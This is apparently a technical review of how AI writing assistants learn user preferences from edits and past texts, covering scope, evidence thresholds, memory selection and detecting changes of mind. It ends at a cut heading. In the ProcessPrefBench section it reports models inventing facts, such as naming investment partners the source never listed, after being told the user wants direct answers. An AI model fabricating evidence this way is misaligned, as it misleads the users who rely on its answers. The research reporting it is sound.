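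C3PO is harder to use with silent edits because it requires a known scope. The phrase "emails to my boss" gives one, but a deleted greeting doesn't, so GPT-4 would have to classify an email to a client as in scope or near scope without the information needed to do so. Training on a wrong classification would build the mistake into the model's weights, where the user could not read or correct it. The near-scope request is still useful as a test, because a model that correctly doesn't apply the preference when asked about the Haitian revolution may still fail on the question about Julia.

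### Finding the right context in a history

Later studies test whether stronger models can judge scope without special training. In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models eight past conversations and a new request, and asked them to infer the preference that applied. In one example, a researcher wants papers with Dr. Chen to focus on classical methods because of an earlier disagreement, but welcomes computational methods in papers with Dr. Park. Each request names the person, place or tool that matters, and the user reveals the preference only by criticizing the assistant's answers.

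A language model wrote the 756 histories and played the users, and people then checked whether each preference was evident in the conversations. To score an answer, another model split the inferred and true preferences into checklists. Precision is the share of the inferred items that the true preference covers, and recall is the share of the true items that the inferred preference covers.

The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. When Kim and colleagues gave it only the conversations that shared the new request's preference, these figures rose to 69.6% and 84.5%, and the other models also improved greatly. Of 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Eight of the ten models also scored about two to five points lower when the history included an opposite preference from another context.

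The models had less trouble writing the answer. When the researchers supplied the true preference, nine of the ten models averaged at least 8.7 out of 10 for satisfying it. Summarizing each conversation first helped the weaker models find more of the true preference, but barely improved their precision.

These models are now old, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how newer ones would perform. But the test was also easier than learning from edits in one important way, because simulated users kept complaining in words until the assistant got it right.

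### When the preference is known but the situation changes

In the newer PairPref benchmark, Lu and colleagues tell the model the user's preference, so it doesn't have to infer one, and vary only the situation. In one pair, the user likes painfully hot food and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

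The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs and tests each model in two ways. When models chose among four ready-made replies, seven of the eight got both situations right in 54% to 66% of pairs, and the eighth, Grok 4.6, did so in 24%. When they wrote their own answers, the success rate was 4% to 18%. The two rates are scored differently, but the gap also appears within the same pairs. When a model had chosen correctly in both situations, it still followed the preference in both of its written answers 72% to 92% of the time.

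For example, in one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the reply recommending ordinary drip coffee. But when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another café.

These results are evidence against retrieving preferences by topic. A classifier given the preference and the request but not the situation recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. A classifier that was also given the situation labeled the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. The preference is relevant to ordering food in both situations, so relevance can't determine whether to follow it. When the same classifier also had to classify whether the preference should apply, it labeled the preference applicable in 88% of the situations that called for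 it and 25% of those that didn't.

Some models did better with a stricter prompt, which included an explicit statement that a preference can be true without being applicable. GPT-6 Astra's rate of following the preference in both written answers fell from 71% to 54%, and its success rate rose from 18% to 27%. But two of the five models with complete results over-applied preferences slightly more often. In the multiple-choice test, the stricter prompt also made seven of the eight models less likely to use a preference that did apply.

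People seem to find these distinctions clear. Two annotators who judged 200 pairs agreed on 99% of the situations, and both confirmed the intended contrast in 90% of the pairs. The researchers had already reworded at least one situation in 107 of the pairs, and all the disagreements with the intended contrast came from those 107. Only a model scored the written answers, and the annotators didn't check its scoring.

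### Deciding before writing

A model can recognize that a preference doesn't fit and still use it when writing. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested four open models of modest size, asking them either to label stored preferences as "Apply" or "Suppress", or to write an answer. One test covers style preferences, such as tone and nicknames, in formal messages, much like the email example. When Gemma 4 31B only had to label the preferences, it correctly suppressed 99% of those that didn't fit. When it wrote the message, those same preferences showed up with an average strength of 9.4 out of 10.

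To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying each preference:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress).

They then told the model that it would have to write an answer after labelling the preferences. This instruction raised s by between 0.3 and 5.2 on average, depending on the model and test, before the model had written any of the answer. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 2.7. Telling the model to print a fixed sentence after labelling had little such effect. The models still ranked fitting preferences above the others almost as well as before, so they could still tell them apart but had become too ready to apply them all.

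This suggests asking for the decision in one call and passing it to a second call that writes the text. In the test with formal messages, doing so reduced the strength of unwanted preferences from 9.4 to 1.1 for Gemma, while its use of the wanted ones stayed at 8.2. When the model had to work out the preferences from earlier conversations, the strength of unwanted ones fell only from 6.8 to 4.9. Giving models more room to reason did not help much.

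With this approach, an email assistant would first decide whether "no greeting" suits a letter to this client, then write the letter. The larger models in PairPref show a similar gap, and Lu and colleagues propose testing the same remedy on them. However, a separate decision is limited by the information available about scope. If the system stored "no greeting" after one edit without recording the occasion, it has little basis for deciding where the preference applies.

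### Corrections that people judged for themselves

In all these tests, researchers or models decided where a preference applied. For *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) instead asked the people who held the preferences. They collected two knowledge workers' conversations with a reading assistant over three months. Each user marked which of their own corrections and requests should carry over to other work, leaving out factual corrections, requests meant only for the current task, and conclusions tied to one situation. The users then judged separately which of their later tasks each resulting standard should affect.

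The 30 corrections yielded 66 cases. For each case, three models answered the later task with no history, with the full earlier conversation, or with a short description of the preference that the model itself had inferred from that conversation. A judge model scored how much the preference shaped each answer on a scale from 0 to 2.

The full conversation raised the average score by 0.20 points, and the short description raised it by 0.24 with an instruction to apply it. The difference between the two was within the margin of error. An instruction to apply the description only when relevant gave lower scores for every model, and for Qwen-Max it removed the gain completely (0.61, compared with 0.62 without any history). Users had judged that the preference should apply in every case, so each omission was a mistake. The study therefore doesn't show whether the more cautious instruction helps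 when a preference shouldn't apply.

Carrying preferences over also raised the share of answers with fabricated evidence, from 5.8% without history to about 10% with it. In one case, a model applied a user's preference for direct answers to questions it could not answer. The user had corrected the assistant for explaining how to find an investor's name instead of giving the name. When the same user later asked who had led each of about fifteen investments, a model with the earlier conversation named a partner for every one, although the source material didn't contain that information.

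In another case, the models carried over the wrong preference, an error that even perfect judgment of scope would not have fixed. A user reading about the market for language models had said they cared about who uses the products and how. All three models summarized the conversation as a preference for checking the credibility of data, which had also come up. Six weeks later, the user asked what a new product was for, and one model responded with ratings of how reliable the numbers were.

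The study has only two users, one of whom is an author, and they gave corrections in words instead of edits. The exact rates of fabrication are also uncertain, because in an audit of 30 answers the judge model marked 12 as seriously flawed, while two human annotators marked 4 and 3. But the procedure could work for edits too, since users could review their own changes and mark the ones that should carry over.

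### Too narrow or too wide

To compare the risks of drawing a scope too narrowly and too widely, let p be the probability that the user wants no greeting in the next text. Let N be the cost of a greeting the user doesn't want, and W the cost of wrongly leaving one out. Dropping the greeting is the better bet when pN > (1 − p)W, or

p > W / (W + N).

One edit can be enough evidence for a narrow rule but not for a wide one. After the single deletion in the worked example, p is about 0.86 for another email to the colleague, where either preference would apply and a missing greeting does little harm. If W equals N, the threshold is 0.5 and the system should drop the greeting. For a first letter to a client, p is only about 0.43, because only the lasting preference would apply. The system should keep the greeting even if both mistakes are equally bad. If offending the client is nine times as bad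 as deleting a line, the system should drop the greeting only once p exceeds 0.9.

When a preference is general, narrow rules make the user repeat the same edit. A user who dislikes stock greetings everywhere and writes regularly to 20 people would have to delete 20 greetings if the system treated each recipient as a separate context. A system that widened the rule after deletions for three quite different recipients would spare the user most of that work. The harm from a mistake also depends on the preference. Slightly shorter sentences in a letter to a client are unlikely to upset anyone, so the system can extend that preference sooner than a preference for using nicknames or omitting greetings.

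A rule that is too broad can also reinforce itself. A missing greeting is easy to overlook, and if the user sends the client's letter without noticing, CIPHER counts the unedited draft as approved and stores "no greeting" for letters to clients as well.

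## How much evidence should an inferred preference have before it is kept?

The cost rule for greetings extends to any inferred preference. If w is the cost of applying a preference the user doesn't have, and m the cost of withholding one the user does have, the system should apply the preference when

p > w / (w + m).

Suppose leaving out a wanted greeting is three times as bad as leaving in an unwanted one, so w = 3 and m = 1. The threshold is then 0.75. After the single deletion in the worked example, the lasting preference has a probability of 0.43. Applying it everywhere would have an expected loss of 0.57 × 3 = 1.71, compared with 0.43 × 1 = 0.43 for withholding it, so the system should wait. Once the user has deleted the greeting from the formal letter too, the probability is 0.83. The expected losses are now 0.52 for applying the preference and 0.83 for withholding it, so the system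 should start leaving the greeting out.

With different costs, the same evidence can lead to a different decision:

| w | m | Threshold | One deletion (0.43) | Deletions in the email and the letter (0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | Apply | Apply |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Withhold | Apply |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Withhold | Apply |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | Withhold | Withhold |

When w is 9, the system would need a deletion in a third, equally different context, which would raise the probability to 0.96.

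The system should apply a preference once the odds in its favour exceed w to m. The lasting preference started at odds of 3 to 7, so reaching 3 to 1 takes evidence that favours it by 7 to 1 over the other explanations combined. The deletion in the email favours it by 1.75 to 1, and the deletion in the letter by a further 6.4 to 1.

A system needs a low threshold for keeping a record of a possible preference and a higher one for acting on it. If it discards every guess below 0.75 along with the evidence, it has no record of the first deletion when the user edits the letter. It starts again from its prior, reaches only 0.69, and discards that guess too. It could repeat this with every letter, even though the first two deletions together were enough to reach 0.75.

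### Testing a guess against the user's other texts

A real system rarely has trustworthy probabilities for its guesses. It can instead check whether the user's other texts show the same preference. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, introduced a method that does this. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, developed it into a method called PROSE. Both methods take these steps:

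1. The system drafts a text using the preferences it has inferred so far. The user writes their own version of the same text.
2. A language model compares the two versions and changes the preference description to explain the differences.
3. The system writes a new draft from the changed description and compares again, for up to three rounds in PREDICT and five in PROSE. It stops early if the draft matches the user's text.
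4. The model splits the description into components. For example, "write a tweet with emojis and alliterations" becomes "use emojis" and "use alliterations".
5. The model scores each component against earlier texts by the same user, from −2 if a text strongly contradicts it to +2 if the text strongly confirms it. A neutral text scores 0.
6. The system drops any component whose average score is below a threshold.

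PREDICT uses a threshold of 0.25 and drops nothing until it has at least two texts to check, so that one faulty score can't remove a correct preference. For PROSE, the researchers tuned the threshold for each language model and chose values from 0.25 to 0.75. These thresholds are cut-offs on an average score, not probabilities, and they don't account for how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose the description of preferences inferred after the meeting email has three components, and the system has three earlier emails that the user wrote unaided. None of them has a stock greeting, so "no stock greeting" scores 2 on all three. Two are short and one is long, so "about 40 words" scores 2, 2 and −2, averaging 0.67. One explains a change of plan and the other two involve no change of plan, so "never explain a change of plan" scores −2, 0 and 0, averaging −0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the system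 keeps the first two components and drops the last.

In step 3, PROSE redrafts the text to check whether its explanation of an edit would have produced what the user wrote. CIPHER explains the edit once and stores the explanation without this test. In one run, the simulated user wanted, among other things, archaic language in the style of a podcast. The first description mentioned a "poetic and narrative style", and the second correctly identified the podcast format. But by the fifth round, the description also included preferences for episode titles "evoking transformation and mystery" and an ending with "harmony and enlightenment", which probably came from the subject of that one text. Redrafting can add false preferences along with true ones, so PROSE checks them against earlier texts to remove the false ones.

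### How much the check contributes

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME, a benchmark they had built for PREDICT and then refined. In PLUME, GPT-4o simulates five users who write summaries and four who write emails. Each user has four fixed preferences and writes five texts. A judge model scores how clearly the assistant's writing shows each true preference, again from −2 to +2. The table gives averages over both tasks and four language models. The last column converts each score to a scale where 0% is the score for writing without any preferences and 100% is the score for writing with the true ones.

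| Method | Score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER (k = 1) | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE without the check against earlier texts | 1.02 | 71% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| Past texts as examples, no description | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and past texts together | 1.49 | 88% |
| True preferences supplied | 1.83 | 100% |

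The paper's main result, a 33% improvement over CIPHER, is the difference between 40% and 73% on this scale. About 21 of those 33 points come from better prompts, since CIPHER's procedure improved by that much when the researchers ran it with PROSE's wording. Repeated redrafting accounts for nearly all the rest, but it made the full method use about six times as many tokens as the single-pass version.

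Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the check against earlier texts added only 1.7 points, within the margin of error. In the PREDICT experiments it added 5.2 points for emails and 1.6 for summaries, although the paper's text swaps these figures. It also added 7.0 points in a simple grid game where the system had to infer which shapes and colours a player liked. None of these gains was much larger than the variation between runs.

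The PLUME benchmark probably understates the value of the check, because its score measures only whether the true preferences appear in the writing. Following a false preference as well doesn't lower a text's score unless it interferes with a true one. According to the researchers, the check removed components such as "be concise and direct", which the model would have followed anyway, and "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one text. Neither removal changed the score much, but a real user might care a great deal about an unwanted habit in every draft.

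The check also made mistakes. For one user who wanted rhetorical questions, the system had inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly". The user's texts contained many of them, so the model dropped the whole component even though only the word "sparingly" was wrong.

PLUME has a more serious limitation for judging scope. The system is always given the user and the kind of document, so it checks each guess only against texts from the same context. Those checks can't distinguish a lasting preference from one that applies only to colleagues. Checking texts from other contexts would help, but only if the system kept the scores separate. If "no greeting" scores 2 in every email to colleagues and −2 in every letter to clients, the separate scores show that the preference applies to colleagues but not to clients. The average is 0, so a system that used only the average would drop a real preference.

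### Whole texts instead of edits

PROSE learns from texts that the user writes without seeing a draft, partly because a draft can influence the person who edits it. In an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, the system wrongly inferred a preference for questions and answers and drafted a summary of an article on hot dogs in that format. The simulated user, who wanted only a style suited to young children, made the wording more childlike but kept the questions and answers. When it wrote the summary from scratch, it used no questions and answers. A system that learned from the edited version could take the surviving format as confirmation of its mistake. The people Baumler and colleagues studied likewise left much of the model's wording in place.

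Independent texts, which the user writes from scratch, also show the difference between a draft that follows all of the user's preferences and one that follows only two-thirds of them. In Gao and colleagues' protocol, the two drafts can look the same because an acceptable draft receives no edits. The system can also learn from every independent text, even when the user would have accepted its draft.

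The drawback is that the user has to write the whole text, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Emails the user wrote before adopting the assistant would be a more practical source, though they become less representative as the user's preferences change.

Comparing two independently written texts also introduces noise that edits mostly avoid. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o summarized the hot dog article as a haiku twice, with identical instructions. The edit distance between the two haiku was 17, and their distances from an ordinary one-sentence summary were 16 and 17. Texts that follow the same preference can therefore differ as much as texts that don't, and a model that has to explain the differences may invent preferences to account for accidental ones. An edit leaves some of the text unchanged, so the model has fewer differences to explain.

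A text written from scratch shows how the user writes, while an edited draft shows what the user was willing to send. Baumler and colleagues' participants were content with texts that differed from their unaided writing, so users may not want a system to imitate that writing exactly. A system could guess preferences from edits and check those guesses against older texts. If the emails the user sent before adopting the assistant rarely opened with a stock greeting, the user probably deleted the greeting out of long-standing habit.

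### Showing the model past texts

The system could also skip the description and put the user's past texts directly into the model's instructions as examples. On PLUME, these examples worked better than PROSE on average. They did best when the user wanted a particular format, such as a screenplay or a tweet. PROSE tended to break "write in the style of a tweet" into several partial rules, such as using one or two hashtags, which together still missed the format. Descriptions did better for some preferences about tone, such as "be sharply critical". Descriptions also benefited more from a capable model, and with GPT-4o, PROSE scored 1.35 and examples scored 1.32.

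Combining the two gave the best results. In a small evaluation, 16 people compared texts written for preferences that the researchers had fixed, not for the participants' own. They chose the combined method's texts over those from examples alone 69% of the time and over CIPHER's 92% of the time.

The case for examples seems to depend on having texts the user wrote themselves. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also ran the methods on Gao and colleagues' benchmark, where the simulated user edits drafts, and told each method the type of document. With examples, the average edit distance was 104 for summaries and 53 for emails, compared with 108 and 48 without learning. PROSE reduced it to 9 for summaries and 14 for emails. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't explain why examples failed there, but Gao and colleagues had found a similar result for emails.

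Even where examples work well, they make it harder to control how much evidence a preference needs. The model selects which features of the past texts to copy, so the system has no separate inferred preference to apply a threshold to. If four of the five examples are emails to colleagues with no greeting, the model may omit the greeting from a letter to a client, and neither the user nor the developer can see why. A user can delete "no greeting" from a description, but to remove it from a set of examples, they have to find and replace the texts that suggest it. Examples also take up about ten times as much space in the model's instructions as a description does.

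### Counting supporting events

A simpler safeguard is to require a minimum number of supporting events. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersonaMem-v3* when building a benchmark for personal assistants from more than a million social media events. The data cover 200 users over 30 days and include likes, saves, long views and skips.

One approach assumes that each event has several possible explanations. When an event seems to express interest or dislike, a language model proposes up to three candidate preferences and gives each a confidence score. If someone saves a video of a dog on a mountain trail, the candidates might be dogs, hiking and landscape photography. The model deliberately proposes too many candidates, and the rest of the user's history narrows them down. Another saved hiking video without a dog, for example, would support hiking but not dogs. Skipped posts make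 up nearly 64% of the events. A single skip isn't treated as evidence, because the user may have been busy or distracted, but many similar skips in a short time can establish a dislike.

An explicit event that supports a candidate preference, such as a like, adds 1 point, and an implicit one, such as a long view, adds half a point. Contradictory events weaken the candidate. To enter the user's profile as a long-term preference, a candidate needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit (20 likes) or 50 if it is implicit (100 long views). It must also have started with a confidence of at least 0.75, or 0.55 for a dislike. Short-term interests, such as those tied to a trip, need only 3 points because they have less time to gather support.

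Jiang and colleagues chose these values by trial for this dataset, where the average user produces more than 4,000 events a month, so developers can't simply reuse them for edits. If the user in the earlier example writes ten emails a month to the colleague and deletes every greeting, reaching 20 deletions will take two months.

Keeping several candidates improves on CIPHER, which stores one explanation and discards the rest. For the email, a system could keep both "no stock greetings" and "no stock greetings with colleagues" and see which one later edits support. But a simple count gives every edit the same weight, whether or not it helps distinguish between the candidates. Twenty deletions in emails to the colleague would add 20 points to both and leave them tied. Counting different contexts would therefore be more useful than counting edits.

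Jiang and colleagues also traced how interest in topics changed over the 30 days. Of 1,554 sustained trajectories, each following one user's engagement with one category, 77% were reinforced by repeated engagement, 13% faded, 8% were newly emerging, and 1% were short bursts. A system that only added points would be slow to detect that an interest had faded.

These figures are weak evidence of how often a single event reflects something lasting. They cover interests that had already persisted long enough to count as sustained, which probably also explains why bursts are so rare. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset replaces individual people with synthetic users, sampled from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. Pooling may make interests look steadier than they are in any one person. A month is also too short to reveal most changes in writing style.

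Other systems require agreement over time instead of a fixed number. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that can learn preferences from past conversations. It adds an inferred preference only when the evidence is consistent across sessions. The user's current request overrides anything in memory, and a preference the user stated overrides one the system inferred. If the user rejects an inferred preference, the system can't add it again automatically.

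Requiring agreement across sessions helps rule out a shared cause such as haste, which counting edits does not, because deletions a week apart are less likely to have the same cause. However, both deletions could still come from emails to the same colleague, so the rule doesn't show how widely the preference applies. Deng and colleagues give no minimum number of sessions, and their experiments measure how well the assistant carries out tasks in a car, not how well it learns preferences.

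The ban on relearning rejected preferences is sensible because an explicit "no" is stronger evidence than several ambiguous edits. But a user who rejected the preference "no greeting" last year and now wants it would have to say so, because the system would not relearn it however many greetings they deleted.

### Learning what to keep when discarded guesses give no feedback

The methods so far use thresholds that the developers set. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, let a system learn from experience which facts about a user to store. Their assistant has limited memory and deletes the oldest entry when it runs out of room. Let η be the probability that a later conversation will make use of a fact. Storing a useful fact brings a gain of b, storing a useless one costs c_store, and skipping a useful one costs c_miss. Storing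 is the better choice when

η > c_store / (b + c_store + c_miss).

This is the rule w/(w + m) again, with w = c_store and m = b + c_miss. But η is the probability that a fact will be useful, while p is the probability that a preference is real, and the two can differ. For example, a false belief that the user dislikes greetings might come up in every later draft and seem very useful.

A system that learns η can observe whether a conversation later used a fact it stored, but it never finds out whether a fact it skipped would have helped. Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting, because a shopper learns whether an apple is good only by buying it. If the system wrongly decides that a type of fact is useless, it will stop storing such facts and never see the evidence that would correct the mistake.

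The feedback also arrives late. In the two datasets that Ji and colleagues used, only 14% and 20% of facts ever proved useful, and those facts first came up after an average of 13 and 30 sessions. A fact that no conversation has used yet may be worthless, or it may become useful later.

Their method, Warm-Start UCB, deals with these problems in three ways:

- It starts from a model trained on other users, so it doesn't have to learn everything from one person's history.
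- It adds a bonus to its estimate of η when it is uncertain, which leads it to store unfamiliar types of fact and find out whether they are useful.
- It waits a fixed time for each fact to prove useful and lowers its threshold to allow for those that take longer. If only half of the useful facts come up within that time, the estimates will be about half of their true values, so the method halves the threshold too.

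The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated users. The table gives results for the longer histories, which contain about 2,450 facts per user. It shows the percentage of times a useful fact was still in memory when it was needed later.

| What the system stores | Room for 120 facts | Room for 500 | Room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20.2 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Facts a language model considers lasting (best version) | 19.7 | 45.6 | 63.5 |
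| Facts chosen by Warm-Start UCB | 25.2 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Only facts that will prove useful | 54.3 | 97.5 | 100 |

The second row gives reason for caution about filtering inferred preferences by asking a language model which ones look lasting. With room for 1,000 facts, this filter lost many more useful facts than storing everything. It helped only in the shorter histories when memory was very small. Warm-Start UCB did better than storing everything at every memory size, but the gain was modest and still far from perfect selection.

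Space is much less of a constraint for writing preferences, because a description such as "short sentences, no greeting" takes only a few words. A system can therefore keep hundreds of tentative guesses, along with the edits that suggested them. It should leave these guesses out of its drafting instructions, though, since models often follow a preference simply because it is there.

Edits also provide feedback that Ji and colleagues' assistant lacks. If the system withholds the preference "no greeting", the next draft contains a greeting, and the preference can still gain support if the user deletes that greeting. Applying the preference is riskier because a missing greeting is easy to overlook. In both settings, the system should lean towards the choice that will teach it more, which is to store a doubtful fact in Ji and colleagues' case and to leave the greeting in when the preference is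 doubtful. The formula w/(w + m) leaves out this benefit because it covers only the next text. When p is just above the threshold, including a greeting in one more draft may be worthwhile even though it is a slightly worse choice for that draft.

### Do high thresholds lose rare preferences?

High thresholds can exclude preferences that are real but seldom relevant. Suppose a user writes two condolence notes a year and always deletes the cheerful closing line from the draft. A system would take ten years to learn this preference if it required 20 deletions, but about six months if it required agreement across sessions. PROSE's averaging could also exclude the preference. If the system compares it with three earlier texts and only one is a condolence note, the scores are 2, 0 and 0. The average of 0.67 passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75. If none of the three is a condolence note,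 the average is 0 and the system drops the preference.

This is a strong objection to rules based on counts, but a weaker one to a threshold on probability. Rarity doesn't change the threshold, w/(w + m), because a mistake in either direction can happen only when the user writes a condolence note. If the system limits the preference to such notes, a single deletion may be enough. With the figures from the worked example, the probability that the user wants the line removed from the next condolence note is 0.86, since only noise counts against it. Even if wrongly removing the line is three times as bad as wrongly leaving it in, the threshold is only 0.75, so the preference passes.

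A system can also avoid much of the problem by counting only the texts in which a preference could have appeared. Deletions in both of a user's condolence notes are good evidence, even though the user writes 1,200 texts a year. Texts whose drafts had no closing line should not count against the preference, but they do in PROSE, which averages in their zeros. PROSE does keep the user's texts when it drops a component, so if the same preference appears again, the earlier note can still support it.

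Waiting for more edits is still a poor strategy for some preferences that rarely apply. A user who gets 100 unwanted greetings a month would hardly notice deleting three extra ones, but collecting edits to three condolence notes would take more than a year. If the system can't safely apply its guess to the next note, it may be better to ask the user.

None of these studies shows how many real writing preferences a high threshold would lose. In PLUME, each user's preferences apply to all of their texts, so none of the preferences is rare. In PersonaMem-v3, a long-term preference that falls short of 20 or 50 points never enters the user's profile, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an assistant for failing to learn it.

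## How can a system tell a change of mind from a temporary exception?

A system needs time to collect evidence about a preference, and the preference can change in the meantime. Suppose a user has shortened nearly every email draft for months, so the system now writes short ones. Today the user adds three paragraphs to a draft. The system has to decide whether the next draft should be long or short.

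Let the probability that the user's taste has changed since the last draft be 0.05. A user who has changed lengthens a short draft with probability 0.8, and one who hasn't makes such an exception with probability 0.1. These numbers are again invented. After the edit, the probability of a real change is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30.

If the user lengthens the next draft as well, it becomes

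(0.05 × 0.8²) / (0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.1²) = 0.77.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should keep writing short drafts after one contrary edit and switch to longer ones after two. If the user lengthens one draft but not the next, the probability that their preference has changed falls to 0.09.

The figure of 0.77 assumes that the user's preference does not change again between the two edits. If it could also have changed in that interval, again with probability 0.05, the figure is 0.80. Exceptions can also share a cause, as the two hurried deletions did. If both edits were made for a project that needs detailed emails, for example, the system would overestimate the chance that the preference had changed.

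### How often people change, and how often they make exceptions

A system that expects frequent changes adapts sooner, but exceptions also mislead it more easily. The table shows the same calculation for three rates of change. The last two columns apply to a system that switches once the probability passes 0.5 and starts counting again whenever the user doesn't lengthen a draft.

| Assumed chance of a change | After one contrary edit | After two | After three | Average drafts before it follows a real change | Average drafts before a false switch |
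|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 4.8 | 1,110 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 110 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 10 |

Making false switches about ten times rarer adds only one and a half to two drafts of delay. Statisticians know this pattern from the theory of change detection. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) derives bounds in which the delay grows only with the logarithm of the required protection against false alarms and is shorter for larger changes.

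A system needs either an estimate of how often preferences change or a method that works without one. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) describes a learning rule that doesn't need the rate of change and instead responds to how surprising each observation is. The rule came close to the best possible performance when changes were common, but its estimates became unstable when little changed. A system can also learn the rate from data, either as one rate for everything or as a separate rate for each option, as in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013). Separate rates would suit a user whose taste in length changes more often than their taste in greetings. But if each preference changes once a year, one user's edits provide very little data about the rate.

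The measured rate of preference change depends heavily on how large a shift counts as a change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants repeatedly named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same preferences again. Of the 470 experiences that went ahead and had complete ratings, 17.5% were followed by a shift of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. The share is 46% with a threshold of two points and 7% with a threshold of four.

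These figures are only a rough guide for a drafting system. The ratings covered topics like food, daily routines and work habits, but not writing style. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training. Some of the shifts may have been inconsistent answers or passing moods.

Exceptions may be much more common than the 0.1 in the calculation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) estimates that stable differences between people account for only about 27% of the variation in the psychological traits expressed in their writing. The rest is variation within the same person and measurement noise. If an unchanged user made exceptions with probability 0.3, two contrary edits in a row would raise the probability of a change of mind only to 0.27, and three to 0.50.

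The system might be able to observe the cause of much of this variation. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) models behaviour as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where τ is a person's stable level, s(X) is their response to the situation and ε is noise. Suppose the long email went to a new colleague who needed background, and a user who normally likes short emails would lengthen such a draft with probability 0.6. The edit then raises the probability that the user's preference has changed only from 0.05 to 0.07. Edits from new contexts help show where a preference applies, but a contrary edit is the strongest evidence of a change when it comes from a familiar context.

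### Second thoughts within one revision

People also change their minds while revising a single text. A user may delete a paragraph of background from an email, reread the email and put the paragraph back. The revised text looks as if the user had never touched the paragraph.

Researchers who study writing recover abandoned wording by logging keystrokes. In an example from *Realizing a New Research Agenda for Writing-to-Learn*, a writer typed "Now I am", deleted the last two words and ended up with "Now it is finished". Only the log shows the abandoned beginning. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed logs of 869 sessions in which people revised the abstracts of scientific papers, some of them written by AI. The logs contain 236,033 small edits, or about 270 per session. A drafting system would receive only the net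 result of these edits.

Even a log of edits can lose evidence of a change of mind if software cleans it up. *From product scoring to online language processing* resolved undone and redone changes according to the text that remained. The editing interface in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) instead kept every edit in order as writers revised AI-written text.

If a user deletes a paragraph and then restores it, they have at least read it, so their keeping it is better evidence of what they want than their keeping a paragraph they may have skimmed. Restoring it may also indicate an exception, if the user first cut the background out of habit and then remembered that this reader needed it. None of these studies tested whether such traces help predict a user's later edits, and Lan and colleagues list how intentions evolve during revision as a direction for future research.

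### What a system forgets when it favours recent edits

A system can detect shifts over months only by comparing many revisions. The simplest way to follow these shifts is to give recent edits more weight. Systems that recommend things like films and products have long used exponential decay for this. Evidence that is t days old gets the weight 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, an edit from six months ago has about 1/64 of the weight of one made today.

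The original justification for this formula was the curve of human forgetting, but *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (2010) points out that people's ratings change for other reasons too. In its data, interests stayed almost the same for about ten days and changed noticeably only after that, so a formula that discounts evidence from the first day starts too early.

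Decay also treats old evidence as outdated even when nothing has replaced it. For the user who writes only two condolence notes a year, the edit to the last note has lost nearly all its weight by the time the next one is due. *Dynamic Forgetting and Spatio-Temporal Periodic Interest Modeling for Local-Life Service Recommendation* (2025) adds "review points" to the forgetting curve, at which older behaviour from the same part of a cycle regains some weight. A drafting system could get a similar effect by measuring an edit's age by the number of texts of the same kind written since, instead of in days. If decay is so fast that the system follows only the latest edit, it will turn every exception into the new rule.

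A system can store short-term and long-term interests separately so that it doesn't have to choose a single update speed. According to the survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024), researchers began drawing this distinction in the mid-2000s. *MATE* (2026), a recent recommender, keeps two memories for each user. The long-term memory changes slowly and responds most to behaviour that fits repeated patterns in the user's history, while the short-term memory changes quickly and discounts older information more.

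Suppose the fast and slow stores each keep a score for length, from −1 for "shorten" to +1 for "lengthen", and move it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new edit. Both scores start at −1. If the fast score moves half of the way each time, it becomes positive after the user lengthens two emails in a row. If the slow score moves a tenth of the way, it becomes positive after seven. From the second email to the sixth, the scores have opposite signs, and the system still needs a rule for which one to follow. It is also hardest to tell a lasting change from a run of exceptions during these emails.

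### Writing down what changed

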